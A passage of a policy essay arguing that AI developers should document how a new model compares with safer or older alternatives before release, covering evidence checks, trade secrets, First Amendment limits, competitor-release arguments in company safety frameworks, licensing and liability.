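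A comparison with existing models should add little delay, because it can happen during safety testing. Under the EU code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations, and a developer could test its older model over the same period. NEPA's long delays come from much broader studies and from lawsuits. The greater danger is that opponents could use a small omission to block a release for months, so courts should be able to stop a release only for a serious omission.

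With AI, writing the documents takes almost no effort. Ball imagined the dentist asking the model to write its own compliance documents, then wondering whether this use needed an assessment too. This reduces the burden on honest firms, but it also removes an incentive that environmental impact statements create, because some builders reduce a project's harm to avoid writing one. A polished 80-page comparison would also no longer be evidence that anyone at the company had thought about the alternatives.

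Reviewers should therefore ask for evidence that is harder to invent than an explanation. The EU code requires developers to include at least five random samples of a model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks. An alternatives record could include such samples for every model in the comparison. The regulator could also rerun a few tests without announcing in advance which ones. It could use AI to help search the files for contradictions, though a person should check any serious accusation.

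The developer would still control most of the evidence. It could hide an unreleased model that performed well or test the older model carelessly. Placing the burden of proof on the developer, as REACH does, would make missing evidence count against it but would not reveal a biased test. The EU code already calls for developers to use suitable tools and instructions to bring out a model's full abilities when they test for danger. Developers should have to put the same effort into the old model as the new one when they compare usefulness, and outside evaluators should have access to both.

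### Trade secrets and free speech

A full record could reveal unreleased models, costs and business plans. It could also show attackers which model is best at a dangerous task. SB 53 lets developers remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what they publish, but they must describe and justify the cuts and keep the full version for five years. Late in the legislative process, lawmakers also made the assessments of internal use confidential, according to the California Legislature.

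An alternatives law could give the regulator the full record and the public a summary. The summary should at least name the types of options considered, show how they compared on each broad kind of task, and give the main reason for rejecting each one. If developers could withhold all of this, outsiders could not suggest a missing option.

American developers might also argue that a forced explanation violates the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak. Courts generally let states require companies to disclose factual, uncontroversial information about a product, but are more suspicious of requirements to give opinions. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that California had probably violated the First Amendment by requiring online businesses to report whether their services could expose children to harmful content and to plan how to reduce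 that risk. The same year, in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, it ruled against a California requirement that social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech.

A requirement to report test results is much easier to defend than a requirement to explain whether society needs a new model, so the duty should focus on measurements, the options considered and the company's actual reasons for its choice. It should avoid asking for views on lawful speech, such as whether a model's political answers are harmful. Even then, the outcome of a legal challenge is uncertain, because explaining why the older model was not good enough requires some judgment.

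State laws face federal opposition too. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) reports that the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by the AI developer xAI against Colorado's algorithmic discrimination law, and that a bipartisan draft bill would temporarily override some state AI laws. Congress could avoid this problem by enacting an alternatives duty nationally, but a federal law would still have to satisfy the First Amendment.

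### When a rival would release anyway

A developer may argue that holding back a model achieves nothing if a competitor will soon sell an equally dangerous one. Several companies have built versions of this argument into their safety frameworks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, lets the company relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed and judge that its adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

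Google DeepMind wrote in its 2025 framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 to separate what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. It argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the world could become less safe.

This concern is reasonable, and the existing rules treat it inconsistently. The EU code excuses developers from its security duties if their model is less capable than one whose weights are already public. SB 53 is stricter about one form of the argument. Its definition of catastrophic risk leaves out information that people can get in similar form elsewhere, but only if the source is not another general-purpose AI model. A California developer therefore cannot exclude a dangerous answer from its assessment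 just because a rival's model would give the same one.

An alternatives law should let developers argue that a rival would supply a similar model anyway, but it should require evidence, as the court did when it rejected the government's claim about replacement coal. The developer would have to name the rival model and test it on the same dangerous tasks, or explain why it expects a release by a certain date. It should also estimate what a second supplier would add, because even if a rival already sells a similar model, another release could lower the price, reach new users or expose the weights to more thieves. The argument is much stronger when a rival has published the weights of an equally dangerous model, and the record could then be short.

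Two rival companies could also each justify a release by predicting the other's. Both records might be accurate, even though the public would be safer if neither company released its model. A regulator that received both records could see this and ask both companies to wait, but it would need legal authority to do so, and developers elsewhere might not cooperate.

### Stronger rules and other approaches

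A substantive duty would let the regulator forbid a release when a safer model would be adequate. This would protect the public better than a record alone if regulators could measure adequacy and risk well. At present they often cannot, and a badly chosen threshold can exclude the safest option, as in the hospital example. The case for a substantive duty is strongest for narrow uses with agreed tests. A state could, for instance, forbid its benefits office from giving a model internet access if the model reads claims equally well without it.

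Licensing would require the government to approve a model before its release. The June executive order expressly avoids creating such a requirement, although ten days later the government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two models. Unlike a procedural duty, licensing can stop a dangerous release. But if a license depends only on whether the model is safe enough, the developer doesn't have to consider weaker models, as is also true of a safety case. A licensing agency could fix this by requiring an alternatives record with each application.

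Liability makes a company pay for harm after it happens. In many American states, someone injured by a badly designed product already has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. If courts applied that rule to AI, an alternatives record could help an injured person prove that the developer knew of a safer option. For that reason, the developer's lawyers might advise staff to write as little as possible. Lawmakers could reduce the incentive to write less by limiting the use of the record in court when the developer made an honest and complete comparison, but this would weaken some injured people's claims.

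Liability for damages may encourage caution, but compensation is a poor remedy for a catastrophe that kills thousands of people or costs more than the developer is worth. A developer can also be hard to sue when a criminal used its model and left little evidence of how they used it. For these risks, the developer has to compare the model with less capable ones before release, whether the regulator can forbid the model or only read the developer's reasons.
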